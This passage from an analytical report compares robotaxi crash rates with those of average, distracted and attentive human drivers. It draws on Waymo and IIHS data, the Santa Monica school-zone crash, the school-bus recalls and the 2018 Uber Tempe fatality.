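| Crossing or angled collision | 23 | 0.46 | 1.18 | 61% lower (41% to 74% lower) |
| Collision with a cyclist | 3 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 19% higher (62% lower to 269% higher) |

The top row most closely matches the typical crash of a phone user. Two crashes is a very small number, but even the cautious end of the interval is a 63% reduction. If Waymo's cars had run into two more vehicles, the reduction would have been 82%.

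Waymo's cars may be hit from behind less often than human drivers, but the evidence in the second row is weaker because the interval includes no difference. The figure for fixed objects, the study's closest category to drifting off the road, is also uncertain because it is based on one crash. The broader single-vehicle category also shows an 85% reduction, with a narrower interval of 60% to 94%, but it seems to include collisions with pedestrians and cyclists.

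Results also differed between cities. Waymo's overall rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, based on two crashes. The San Francisco comparison is rough because the human figures include Oakland and other surrounding areas, while Waymo's cars mostly stayed in the city. Arizona police record crashes with as little as $300 of damage, compared with $1,000 in California and Texas, which probably raises the human rate in Phoenix.

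### Comparing crash types without mileage

*Where ADS Crashes Differ*, by Doyeon Jang, uses 2,450 incidents that companies reported to NHTSA from 2021 to 2026, which allows it to include the companies that do not publish mileage. Of these incidents, 828 happened between 2021 and 2024, the years covered by the national sample of police-reported crashes that Jang used for comparison. A large language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, read each description and sorted the crashes into the national sample's categories.

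For rear-end crashes, Jang used a method called quasi-induced exposure. Every two-car rear-end crash has one car that strikes and one that is struck. If being struck is mostly bad luck, the number of times a group of cars is struck can stand in for its mileage. Among human drivers, the ratio of strikes to times struck is 1.

Driverless cars struck the vehicle ahead about once for every eight times they were struck from behind, a ratio of 0.121 (0.05 to 0.23). This covers only crashes with a significant injury, a tow or an airbag deployment. The counts from Teoh and colleagues give a similar ratio of 0.15 (2 ÷ 13), though the two studies draw on the same federal reports. With Waymo excluded, the ratio was 0.143 (0.00 to 0.45), which is imprecise but is the best sign that other companies' cars also rarely run into the vehicle ahead.

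The method fails if the way driverless cars drive makes other drivers more likely to hit them. If abrupt braking doubled the number of times other drivers ran into them, the measured ratio would be half the true one, which would be about 0.24. Jang looked for this bias by checking how often cars were standing still when hit from behind. Driverless cars were standing still 52% of the time, compared with 65% for human-driven cars, and Jang concluded that the data do not show the bias. This check is not very strong, because a car that brakes abruptly would often still be moving when the car behind hits it.

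Jang also found that single-vehicle crashes made up a smaller share of crashes for driverless cars than for human drivers, 0.19 to 0.56 times as large depending on the definitions. The true share is probably lower still, because the language model tended to put too many crashes in this category. Crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path were also underrepresented, at 0.23 to 0.46 times the human share, but Jang could not reliably check how well the model identified them. Both results compare shares of crashes, not crash rates per mile.

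The companies write the crash descriptions, which seem to affect which vehicle a reader identifies as the striking one. The federal form has a separate field for which part of the car was hit. In 26 crashes, this field indicated that the automated car was the striking vehicle, but the language model, using the descriptions, identified it as the striking vehicle in only 7 of them. Jang therefore based the ratio of 0.121 on the form.

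Teoh and colleagues relied on the crash descriptions to decide which car struck the other. If human readers missed strikes as often as the model did, Waymo's two rear-end strikes would become about seven, and the reduction would fall from 91% to about 66%. That is a pessimistic case, since the model also made errors on other types of crashes and Jang's ratio does not depend on the descriptions.

### Waymo's own figures

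In September 2026, Waymo (2026) updated its safety data to cover more than 270 million driverless miles, over five times as many as the IIHS study. Waymo compares its cars with human drivers in the same counties, gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, and raises the human injury figures to account for the 32% of injury crashes that drivers do not report. By this comparison, its cars had 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths, 82% fewer with any injury, and 82% fewer in which an airbag deployed.

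The 82% reduction in injury crashes is almost the same as the 81% that Teoh and colleagues found in the IIHS study, although the underlying rates are very different. Waymo reports 3.77 injury crashes per million miles for human drivers and 0.67 for its own cars, while the IIHS study reports 1.49 and 0.28. It is reassuring that two methods with different adjustments reach nearly the same reduction, but both depend on Waymo's crash reports and mileage.

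Waymo's breakdown by crash type shows where its cars do least well.

| Injury crashes by type | Expected from human drivers over the same distance | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at junctions | 404 | 15 | 96% fewer |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | 48% fewer |
| With pedestrians | 93 | 7 | 93% fewer |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% fewer |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | 82% fewer |

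Front-to-rear crashes account for nearly half of all Waymo's injury crashes but only about a sixth of those expected from human drivers. These include crashes in which the Waymo car was hit from behind, so the high share does not mean that Waymo's cars often hit the car ahead. If human drivers would have been the striking vehicle in half of the 169 crashes expected of them, and Waymo's cars strike 91% less often, then Waymo's cars would have struck another vehicle in about 8 of their 88 crashes and been struck in the other 80, close to the 85 expected for human drivers.

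By this rough estimate, Waymo has nearly eliminated the rear-end crashes that its own driving can cause, but people run into its cars about as often as they run into each other. Careful human drivers have the same problem, since watching the road ahead does little to stop a texting driver from hitting them from behind.

Insurance claims provide a check independent of police reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study by Di Lillo and colleagues of 25.3 million Waymo miles. Waymo had 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injuries than human drivers in general. Compared only with people driving the newest cars, it had 86% and 90% fewer. Newer cars are more likely to have automatic emergency braking, which Waymo says halves the rate at which they hit the car ahead. This braking therefore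 already prevents some of the crashes that distracted drivers of newer cars would otherwise cause.

### Other operators

According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), most other companies must report their crashes but not their miles, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates. Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, had 41 driverless crashes serious enough for a police report before it stopped driverless operation in October 2023. Teoh and colleagues judged that Cruise's car was or may have been the main contributor in 22% of them, compared with 16% for Waymo. Crossing collisions made up 29% of Cruise's crashes and 17% of Waymo's. Cruise drove mostly on slow streets in San Francisco, so the difference may come from location as much as technology.

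Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, bases its claim that its cars are safer than human drivers mainly on a calculation. According to Axios' *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe* (2026), the company adds up the predicted risks from hardware, software and operations, then compares the total with human crash data adjusted for the roads it uses. CleanTechnica's *The Zoox Safety Case Framework* (2026) lists the sources of the human data, including national crash records and SHRP 2, both of which include distracted drivers.

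Zoox has driven about 3 million miles, which it uses to check its predictions. At the rates above, human drivers would have about 12 police-reported crashes over that distance, but fewer than one with a serious injury. Zoox's mileage could therefore reveal a large difference in minor crashes, but it is too small to show much about serious ones.

Tesla's robotaxis appear to crash more or less often than human drivers depending on which human crashes are counted. Fortune (2026) counted 14 crashes in an estimated 800,000 miles of Tesla's robotaxi service in Austin, or one every 57,000 miles. That is more than four times the rate of police-reported crashes for human drivers in the IIHS study, but slightly lower than Goodall's rate for human drivers of one crash every 50,000 miles, which includes low-speed bumps. Tesla's reporting threshold falls somewhere between those two, so neither comparison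 is fair.

In July 2026, Tesla said that its robotaxis had driven more than 380,000 miles without supervision and with no "notable" incidents (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*). Even if "notable" meant any crash serious enough for a police report, average human drivers would have only about 1.5 such crashes over that distance, and none about one time in five. In November, *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) reported eight crashes in the first two months of service with the Cybercab, Tesla's purpose-built robotaxi. Without the mileage, that count cannot show whether the Cybercab crashes more or less often than a human driver.

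### Empty cars, slow streets and deaths

A robotaxi on its way to a passenger has nobody in it to injure, whereas a human-driven car always has at least a driver. Of the 64 Waymo crashes in the IIHS study, 31 involved an empty car. Of those, 81% damaged only property, compared with 55% of the crashes with people on board. Jang estimates that empty cars account for about 42% of the gap in injuries between driverless and human crashes, once a crash has happened. Waymo replies that its reduction in airbag deployments, which do not depend on whether anyone is in the car, is as large as its reduction in injuries. This is good evidence for the overall result, but it doesn't show how much smaller the injury reduction would be if every car were occupied.

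Waymo's cars also drive on slower roads than most people do. Nearly half of their crashes in the IIHS study happened where the speed limit was 25 mph or lower, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Drifting off the road is probably more common and more dangerous at higher speeds, so part of the gap in single-vehicle crashes may be due to where the cars drive. Waymo has begun driving on motorways, but says it doesn't yet have enough miles there to publish a comparison.

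Waymo has also driven too few miles for a reliable comparison of fatal crashes. In the IIHS data, human drivers on these surface streets were in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, which comes to about six over Waymo's 271 million. Drivers with that same risk would have three or fewer over that distance about 15% of the time by chance. Waymo could therefore have halved the risk of a fatal crash and still be unable to prove it. Minor crashes can't be used instead because they are a poor guide to fatal ones.

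### Taking phone users out of the human average

All of these comparisons use average drivers. Teoh and colleagues consider it equally legitimate to compare driverless cars with how well a person could drive, but Waymo says that calculating a crash rate for attentive drivers would require their mileage, which is not readily available.

The population attributable fraction offers a rough way around this. If phones cause 13.5% of crashes, the upper estimate calculated earlier, drivers who never used a phone at the wheel would crash at 86.5% of the average rate. Waymo's rate is 32% of the average, and 0.32 ÷ 0.865 is 0.37. Waymo would therefore have 63% fewer crashes than phone-free drivers, compared with 68% fewer than all drivers.

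The table repeats the calculation with other estimates from earlier sections. The last column applies them to San Francisco, where Waymo's advantage was smallest among the cities with more than two crashes.

| Human drivers used for comparison | Their crash rate, relative to the average | Waymo's reduction, all cities | Waymo's reduction, San Francisco |
|---|---|---|---|
| All drivers | 100% | 68% | 35% |
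| Phone-free, if phones cause 4% of crashes | 96% | 67% | 32% |
| Phone-free, if phones cause 9% | 91% | 65% | 29% |
| Phone-free, if phones cause 13.5% | 86.5% | 63% | 25% |
| Attentive, using Goodall's ratio of 1.5 | 67% | 52% | 3% |

The phone-free rows depend on three assumptions: phone use causes all of the extra risk associated with it, drivers in Waymo's cities use phones about as much as other Americans, and phones cause the same share of police-reported crashes as of the crashes in SHRP 2, many of which were minor. The formula doesn't count crashes that phone users cause for others, but this doesn't matter here because Waymo's cars share the road with the same phone users.

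Phones matter more for some types of crash than for others. Owens and colleagues found an odds ratio of 7.8 for hitting the vehicle ahead while handling a device. With 4.5% of drivers handling a device, about 23% of these crashes would not happen without phones. Compared with human drivers who didn't use phones, Waymo's reduction in these crashes would be about 88% instead of 91%. Both the odds ratio and Waymo's crash rate, which is based on two crashes, are very uncertain, but no plausible estimate of phone use comes close to explaining the whole gap between Waymo and human drivers.

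The bottom row is the least certain because Goodall's ratio comes mostly from minor crashes. Goodall estimates that attentive drivers crash two-thirds as often as the average driver. Across all cities, they would have to crash less than a third as often as the average driver to match Waymo. In San Francisco, however, adjusting for Goodall's estimate removes almost all of Waymo's advantage.

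## Which failures does the comparison with distracted drivers miss?

Taking phone users out of the human average removes only one kind of mistake. Drivers who are watching the road also speed, run red lights, misjudge gaps and swerve the wrong way, and an automated car that never looks away can make the same mistakes. Several of Waymo's recent problems were of this sort. For example, some of its cars stopped for a school bus with its red lights flashing, then drove past it before the lights went off.

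### Crashes that attention would not have prevented

In *What humanlike errors do autonomous vehicles need to avoid to maximize safety?*, Mueller, Cicchino and Zuby (2020) sorted a national sample of US crashes by the mistakes that contributed to them. The sample comes from a federal survey that sent investigators to crash scenes between 2005 and 2007. In *Challenging common assumptions around autonomous vehicles to maximize safety*, Mueller (2022) reports that it contains 5,471 crashes, weighted to represent about 2.2 million. All happened between 6 a.m. and midnight, brought out an ambulance crew and left at least one vehicle needing a tow.

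The researchers put the drivers' mistakes into five categories. The examples come from IIHS's *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes* (2020).

| Category | Examples | Share of all crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing and perceiving | Distraction, a blocked view, noticing a hazard too late | 23% involved only this category |
| Incapacitation | Alcohol, drugs, illness, falling asleep | 10% |
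| Planning and deciding | Driving too fast for the conditions, illegal manoeuvres, following too closely | 41% |
| Execution and performance | Swerving the wrong way, overcorrecting | 23% |
| Predicting | Misjudging a gap or another vehicle's speed | 17% |

Mueller and colleagues assumed that automated cars would see better than people and could not be drunk or asleep. Such cars would prevent the crashes in the top two rows, which make up 33% of the total. The other 67%, described in the bottom three rows, could remain. The shares in those rows add up to more than 67% because many crashes involved several mistakes. Speeding was a factor in 23% of all crashes and illegal manoeuvres in 15%.

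An attentive, sober driver who was otherwise typical would avoid roughly the same third of crashes, which matches Goodall's estimate from video. The match is partly coincidence, because the sensing category includes failures other than inattention.

The estimate that perfect attention could prevent 33% of crashes is probably too low. If a driver was speeding and reading a message when traffic stopped, the crash counts among the other 67%, although a driver watching the road might have stopped in time. The survey also left out the hours after midnight, when many drunk and tired people are driving, and it predates widespread smartphone use. On the other hand, the estimate assumes that sensors work perfectly and software never fails.

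### Where the "94%" comes from

Mueller and colleagues begin with a well-known figure from the same survey, that driver error is the final failure in 94% of crashes. The survey's investigators usually chose one "critical reason" for each crash. NHTSA's *Critical Reasons for Crashes* (2015) defines this as the immediate reason for the event that led to the crash, often the last failure in a chain. The investigators assigned it to a driver in 94% of crashes, to a vehicle in 2% and to the road or weather in 2%, and left it unknown in the rest. NHTSA warns against treating the critical reason as the cause of the crash or as a finding of fault.

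One of the survey's cases, which Mueller presents in full, shows why the warning matters. A woman was driving downhill round a bend in the rain, at about the 40 mph limit. Her car slid on standing water, crossed the road and hit a utility pole. The rear tyres had no tread, so the investigators recorded worn tyres as the critical reason and listed the wet road and driving too fast for the conditions as associated factors. If they had chosen speed as the critical reason, the crash would have been counted in the 94%. Nothing in the record suggests that she was distracted, and an automated car with the same tyres at the same speed would probably have slid too.

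People often repeat the 94% figure without the warning. According to Transport Topics' *NTSB's Homendy Calls DOT's Serious Crash Stat Misleading*, NHTSA's website attributed 94% of serious crashes to human error in a passage promoting automated vehicles. Jennifer Homendy, who chaired the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, called this dangerous. In Streetsblog's *'It Ain't 94 Percent'* (2022), she argued that the vehicle, the road and the regulator also contribute to crashes. The investigators behind the figure had mostly looked only at the outside of the cars, yet a Maine resident cited it to state legislators as a reason to doubt the value of vehicle inspections, since only 2% of crashes came from mechanical failure.

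People often cite the older Tri-Level study as evidence for the same point. Visual Expert quotes Shinar, who worked on the study, as explaining that it identified behaviour that, if different, would have prevented the accident. Nearly every crash meets that test, because the driver could almost always have gone more slowly or stayed at home. A better road or better tyres might also have prevented many of these crashes.

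The 94% figure therefore does not show that replacing the driver would prevent 94% of crashes. Replacing the driver would not change the tyres or the road, and somebody would still have to decide how fast the car should go. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety and Deployment*, Shetty, Tavafoghi and colleagues expect automated cars to eliminate the many crashes that impaired, distracted and reckless drivers cause, but consider it unclear whether the cars could avoid many of the crashes for which no driver is directly responsible.

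### Could automated cars avoid more than a third?

Partners for Automated Vehicle Education, a coalition of self-driving companies and advocacy groups, rejected the IIHS estimate as soon as it appeared. According to Claims Journal's *Autonomous Vehicle Firms Dispute Insurance Study's Low Estimate of Crash Prevention* (2020), the coalition argued that companies design their cars to obey speed limits and choose safe manoeuvres, and that counting those design choices raises the preventable share to about 72%. That is close to the IIHS third plus the crashes with planning errors (33% + 41% = 74%). Reaching 72% would probably require avoiding nearly all of those crashes, including the ones that also involved a bad swerve.

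The two sides disagree less than it seems from the numbers. Mueller and colleagues asked what would happen if automated cars took the same risks as people, and the coalition replied that they would not take those risks. Waymo's record supports the coalition so far. In the study by Teoh and colleagues, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers, about twice the reduction the IIHS assumptions would give. The comparison is loose, since the IIHS figure covers more serious crashes and is for a hypothetical road with no human drivers. But a fleet that avoided only the mistakes of inattentive and incapacitated people would be unlikely to do so well.

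An automated car's safety therefore depends heavily on its designers' choices. IIHS recommended that such cars drive more slowly than a person would where there are many pedestrians. Six years later, the choice of speed was central to a crash outside a school in California.

### A child in Santa Monica

At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo struck a 9-year-old girl in Santa Monica. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives the most detailed account. After dropping off a passenger in front of an elementary school, the car had turned left and was driving north, empty, at 17 mph. Five vehicles were queued at a stop sign in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the fifth, moved towards its front and crossed quickly between it and the large SUV ahead. The Waymo braked but hit her near its front-right headlight. She had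 minor injuries and did not need an ambulance.

Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) states that the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. In the company's model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. A car at 6 mph has less than a fifth of the energy it has at 14 mph, so the lower speed is a real benefit.

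Waymo's two figures give a rough estimate of how much sooner the car braked, if we assume that both drivers brake at 7.5 m/s², as in the earlier examples, and reach full braking instantly. 17 mph is 7.60 m/s, 14 mph is 6.26 m/s and 6 mph is 2.68 m/s.

- Slowing from 17 to 6 mph takes (7.60² − 2.68²) ÷ 15, or 3.37 metres.
- Slowing from 17 to 14 mph takes (7.60² − 6.26²) ÷ 15, or 1.24 metres.

The Waymo therefore started braking 2.13 metres earlier than the modelled driver would have, which at 17 mph is about 0.3 seconds.

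Philip Koopman, the engineer who argues that a good record does not excuse negligence on a particular occasion, thinks this is the wrong comparison. His *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* argues that a careful driver responds to the setting before any child is visible. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) mentions other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. Koopman argues that a child running out from between vehicles is an ordinary event in that setting, and that a careful driver would already have slowed down. He told Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026) that such a driver might also have taken another route, and that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records.

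The same arithmetic shows how much the approach speed mattered. If the modelled driver takes t seconds to respond, the girl must have appeared 7.6t + 1.24 metres ahead. Waymo's statement does not give t, so the table uses 0.63 seconds, the quickest response in the published formula for Waymo's attentive driver, and 1 second. With those response times, the girl would have appeared 6.0 and 8.8 metres ahead, respectively.

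| Attentive driver's approach speed | Result with a 0.63-second response | Result with a 1-second response |
|---|---|---|
| 25 mph (the speed limit) | Hits her at 25 mph | Hits her at 25 mph |
| 17 mph (the Waymo's speed) | Hits her at 14 mph | Hits her at 14 mph |
| 15 mph | Hits her at 9 mph | Hits her at 8 mph |
| 13 mph | Stops 0.1 m short | Stops 0.8 m short |
| 10 mph | Stops 1.9 m short | Stops 3.0 m short |

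A driver approaching at 10 mph would have stopped before reaching her at any normal reaction time, and could have done so even after responding 0.4 seconds later than Waymo's model of an attentive driver. In this crash, driving 7 mph slower would have helped more than reacting 0.3 seconds sooner than the model, as the car did.

The table also shows, in Waymo's favour, that an attentive person driving at the 25 mph limit would have hit the girl before starting to brake, so the car was much safer than that driver. The crash happened about 40 feet (12 metres) past the end of a 15 mph school zone. If the Waymo had still been going 15 mph, it would have stopped 0.7 to 1 metre short of her, assuming the response time that the figures imply.

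Knowing what speed careful drivers choose on that street at drop-off time would settle the argument, but nobody does. It is also unclear whether the car was doing 17 mph because of the children or because it had just turned a corner. Koopman concedes that outsiders do not know whether it adapted its driving, but he sees no reason to credit Waymo with something it has not said it did. Missy Cummings, a former NHTSA adviser, told Axios that Waymo should release its video. The girl had nearly crossed the car's path when it hit her, so a car arriving slightly later might have missed her without stopping.

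Both federal agencies have asked about more than reaction time. NHTSA opened its investigation on 28 January to find out whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" near a school at drop-off time, including whether it kept to posted speed limits. NTSB's preliminary account of 3 March left every aspect open, including the probable cause, and did not give the car's speed in the 15 mph zone. *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters report in Claims Journal dated 9 November, mentioned NHTSA's investigation again but reported no outcome.

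### Driving past stopped school buses

In most American states, drivers must stop when a school bus shows flashing red lights or extends its stop arm, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars began setting off too early after stopping for school buses. Waymo explained why in a filing to the regulator NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

Waymo designs its cars not to block public buses, school buses and other vehicles that should have priority. A software release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September 2025 changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. After that change, when a car had detected a school bus and stopped for it, the software sometimes calculated that the car was in the bus's way, and the car drove on to clear the road. The mistake came from a wrong prediction combined with a rule that prioritized clearing the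 road over staying stopped.

Waymo identified the fault in October, updated every affected car between 5 and 17 November, and filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles in December. It reported 12 citations from the police or other authorities and no collisions, but there were more incidents than citations. The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 incidents, including one in which a car pulled away while a student was crossing. Education Week (2026) reported nine in Atlanta since May 2025.

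In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles because most of the incidents it had identified happened after the company finished the software update. The inquiry will examine whether the fix was adequate and is not a finding against Waymo. According to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March.

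A later incident had a different cause, a wrong answer from a human assisting the car remotely. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a bus picking up students on a wide road in Austin on 12 January 2026, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. It sent its remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus.

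Five human drivers passed the same bus, four of them before the Waymo moved. Some may not have noticed the signals, and others may have ignored them. Applying the average-driver benchmark requires knowing how often people pass a stopped school bus when they meet one. Waymo has said that its cars do better than people around school buses. Koopman says that, based on the available data, they are perhaps ten times worse, but he gives no calculation, so the ratio is uncertain. The comparison hardly matters under the careful and competent standard, because a careful driver stays stopped.

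These incidents don't raise a crash rate, because nobody was hit. A model of an attentive driver would not reveal them either, because engineers start the model only when there is a risk of collision. A failure-specific benchmark would catch them if it listed behaviours such as passing a stopped school bus, but not if it listed only distracted drivers' typical lapses, such as braking late.

### Closed lanes, police officers and floodwater

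Waymo's problems on motorways followed a similar pattern. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure south of San Francisco on 5 November 2026. The next day, another tried to get round police cars that were deliberately slowing the traffic. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles called Waymo's driverless motorway service an "imminent hazard" and banned it from the state's motorways. Waymo said that nobody was hurt and no car hit anything in the construction closure. It also stopped motorway trips in its other cities.

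Waymo had already paused motorway trips in May and filed a recall in June that described more than a dozen entries into closed work zones, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. NHTSA warned in its notice of that recall that a car might enter a closed zone and continue at speed. Days after the November ban, Waymo filed two more recalls, one for closed motorway lanes and another for junctions where a person is directing traffic, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*.

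Another 2026 recall concerned flooding. NHTSA said that on faster roads, the software might slow a car down but still let it drive into standing water. While working on a permanent fix, Waymo restricted where its cars drive in bad weather and updated their maps. An attentive person can make the same mistake, as the driver with the worn tyres may have done.

In the floodwater case, as with many of the buses, the car responded to the hazard and then kept driving. The construction cases may be different. According to NHTSA's notice, Waymo will enable the cars to detect when they are inside a work zone, which suggests that some of them failed to detect this. A distracted driver can also miss a lane closure, but three drivers are unlikely to miss the same one on the same day unless they are following each other. Waymo's cars share the same software, so they are more likely to make the same mistake.

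### When the machine itself looks away

An automated car cannot be distracted by a phone, but it can react late for other reasons. The most direct is a missed detection, when the sensors pick up a person but the software does not recognise that anyone is there. The software also has to ignore false alarms, so it may wait for several detections in a row before braking.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a system checks the scene ten times a second and brakes after three detections in a row. If it recognises a pedestrian in 90% of checks, it will take 3.7 checks on average, or about 0.4 seconds. If it recognises a pedestrian in dark clothing in only half of its checks, it will take 14 on average, or 1.4 seconds. At 30 mph, the car travels nearly 14 metres in the extra second. In simulators, reading a text delayed braking by about 0.6 seconds, so this car would be worse than a texting driver,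 but only with some pedestrians.

Real systems combine several sensors and use better rules than this. But a fault of this kind would put the same people at risk every night, whereas drivers are no more likely to glance at a phone when a pedestrian is wearing dark clothes than when one is wearing light clothes. An automated system must also predict where a pedestrian it has recognized will go. According to IIHS, the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 struggled to identify her and, once it did, failed to predict that she would cross its path.

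Processing delay has a similar effect. After the sensors register a hazard, the software needs time to interpret it, choose a response and send a command to the brakes. In Santa Monica, an extra delay of 0.3 seconds would have erased the car's whole advantage over the modelled driver. Braking about 0.06 seconds sooner would have stopped it before it reached the girl.

Occlusion, when one object hides another, affects people and machines alike. A system that never looks away still cannot see through an SUV, so the only protection is to drive as if somebody might be behind it. How slowly depends on the time a hidden child needs to reach the car's path, T, and on the time the driver or machine needs to start braking, t. In the worst case, the car and the child would arrive together, so the car is v × T metres away when the child appears. Braking at 7.5 m/s², it stops in time if

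v × t + v² ÷ 15 ≤ v × T, which simplifies to v ≤ 15 × (T − t)

Suppose the child has 1.5 metres to cover and walks at 1.5 metres per second, which takes 1 second. An attentive person who responds in 0.63 seconds can drive at up to 5.6 metres per second, or 12 mph. A machine that responds in 0.35 seconds, which is what the Santa Monica figures imply if the modelled driver took 0.63, can drive at up to 22 mph. A quicker machine can therefore pass parked cars faster than a careful person and be just as safe, so a speed that would be careless for a human driver may not be careless for a Waymo.

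If the child runs at 3 metres per second, however, T falls to half a second. The machine's limit is then about 5 mph, and a human driver has no safe speed. Very few drivers would pass every parked car at 5 mph, and nobody would expect a robotaxi to do so on an empty street at midnight. It is much more reasonable to expect this outside a school at 8:30 in the morning.

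## Does partial automation make drivers more distracted?

According to the field studies so far, partial automation makes drivers more distracted. Drivers eat, groom and handle phones more when the car steers and controls its speed than when they drive it themselves, and some do so more as the weeks pass. A Level 2 system depends on the driver to catch its mistakes, but the driver has less reason to watch as those mistakes become rarer.

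### Why watching is harder than driving

Steering keeps a driver's eyes on the road because the car drifts if the driver looks away for long. With partial automation, looking away almost never has consequences, and each uneventful glance away makes the next one seem safe.

Researchers call the result automation complacency. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reviews evidence of it in air traffic control, aviation crashes and the grounding of a passenger ship. People are worse at noticing failures in systems that seldom fail, so they tend to be less watchful when supervising more reliable systems. UNECE acknowledges the same problem in the introduction to Regulation No. 171, its rule for Level 2 systems.

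Guy Mangiamele of AMCI Testing, a firm that evaluates car technology, praises Tesla's Full Self-Driving, which is a Level 2 system despite its name. But in Carscoops' *Self-Driving Tech Was Supposed To Be Safer*, he warns that it will eventually make a mistake, perhaps after 500 or 1,000 miles. At an average of 40 mph, 1,000 miles takes 25 hours. The driver would have to watch the whole time to catch one error, and might then have only a second or two to respond.

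### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV fitted with Uber's experimental automated driving system hit and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber intended the system to eventually need no driver, but during testing it paid an operator to sit at the wheel, watch the road and take over in an emergency, a job much like that of a driver using partial automation.

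NTSB reconstructed the last six seconds from the car's data and an inward-facing camera. The car was travelling at about 44 mph.

| Seconds before impact | Uber's system | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | Has not detected the pedestrian | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the pedestrian and classes her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 | Lidar, a laser sensor, classes her as an unknown, stationary object | Looking down |
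| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "unknown" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classes her as a bicycle, then predicts that it will stay in the next lane | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Classes her as unknown and plans to steer around her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognises a bicycle in its path and an emergency, but holds back braking for 1 second | Looks up at about 1.0 |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually | Looking at the road |
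| 0.02 | Hands over control | Turns the wheel, at 39 mph |

The system detected the pedestrian in plenty of time but never identified that she was crossing. Each time it changed her classification, it discarded her previous positions, so it could not predict her path. Uber also had not designed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

Uber added the 1-second pause because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The pause allowed time for the hazard to disappear or the operator to take over. After it, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent the crash entirely. Uber had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking, partly because the two radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the pedestrian's movements, assuming that its sensors worked perfectly. With its standard braking on, the car avoided her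 in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three.

The operator told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but the tablet's data showed no interaction before the crash, and records from a video service showed her account streaming a television show throughout the trip. She was looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving. On an earlier lap, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight on the same stretch of road. In the three minutes or so before the crash, she looked down 23 times, seven of them for at least 3 seconds.

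An attentive driver would probably have avoided the crash or reduced its severity. The pedestrian was in normal view 3.9 seconds before impact, when the car was 74 metres away. Full braking on that road would have stopped the car in about 22 metres, so a driver had roughly 2.6 seconds to start braking. The NTSB gives 1.9 seconds, apparently by subtracting the time needed to stop from the 3.9 seconds. When the operator looked up, the car was about 18 metres away, too close to stop even if she had braked instantly.

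The NTSB concluded that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency. Uber banned phones at the wheel and could fire operators who used them, but supervisors rarely checked the camera footage that would have shown her breaking the rule. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew from two operators to one. The NTSB also cited the pedestrian, who had taken drugs and crossed outside a crosswalk, and Arizona's inadequate oversight of the testing.

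An attentive person driving the car without automation would probably have been safer than a capable machine with a bored supervisor, and so would the standard Volvo with its own emergency braking.

### A month with the system on

A test operator watching television is an extreme case. The best evidence on ordinary drivers comes from two experiments in which IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's AgeLab lent people cars for a month. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) describes both.

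In the first, 29 volunteers drove a 2017 Volvo S90 with Pilot Assist, which keeps the car in its lane and at a set distance from the one ahead. On highways, they did more visual-manual tasks, such as eating or checking a phone, with the system on than with it off. Volvo updated the software during the three-year study, so the researchers split the drivers into three groups. With the system on, the first two groups were more distracted in the second half of the month than in the first. The third was equally distracted in both halves, for more than 30% of the time. Motor1 misreported this share of time as a 30% increase in distraction.

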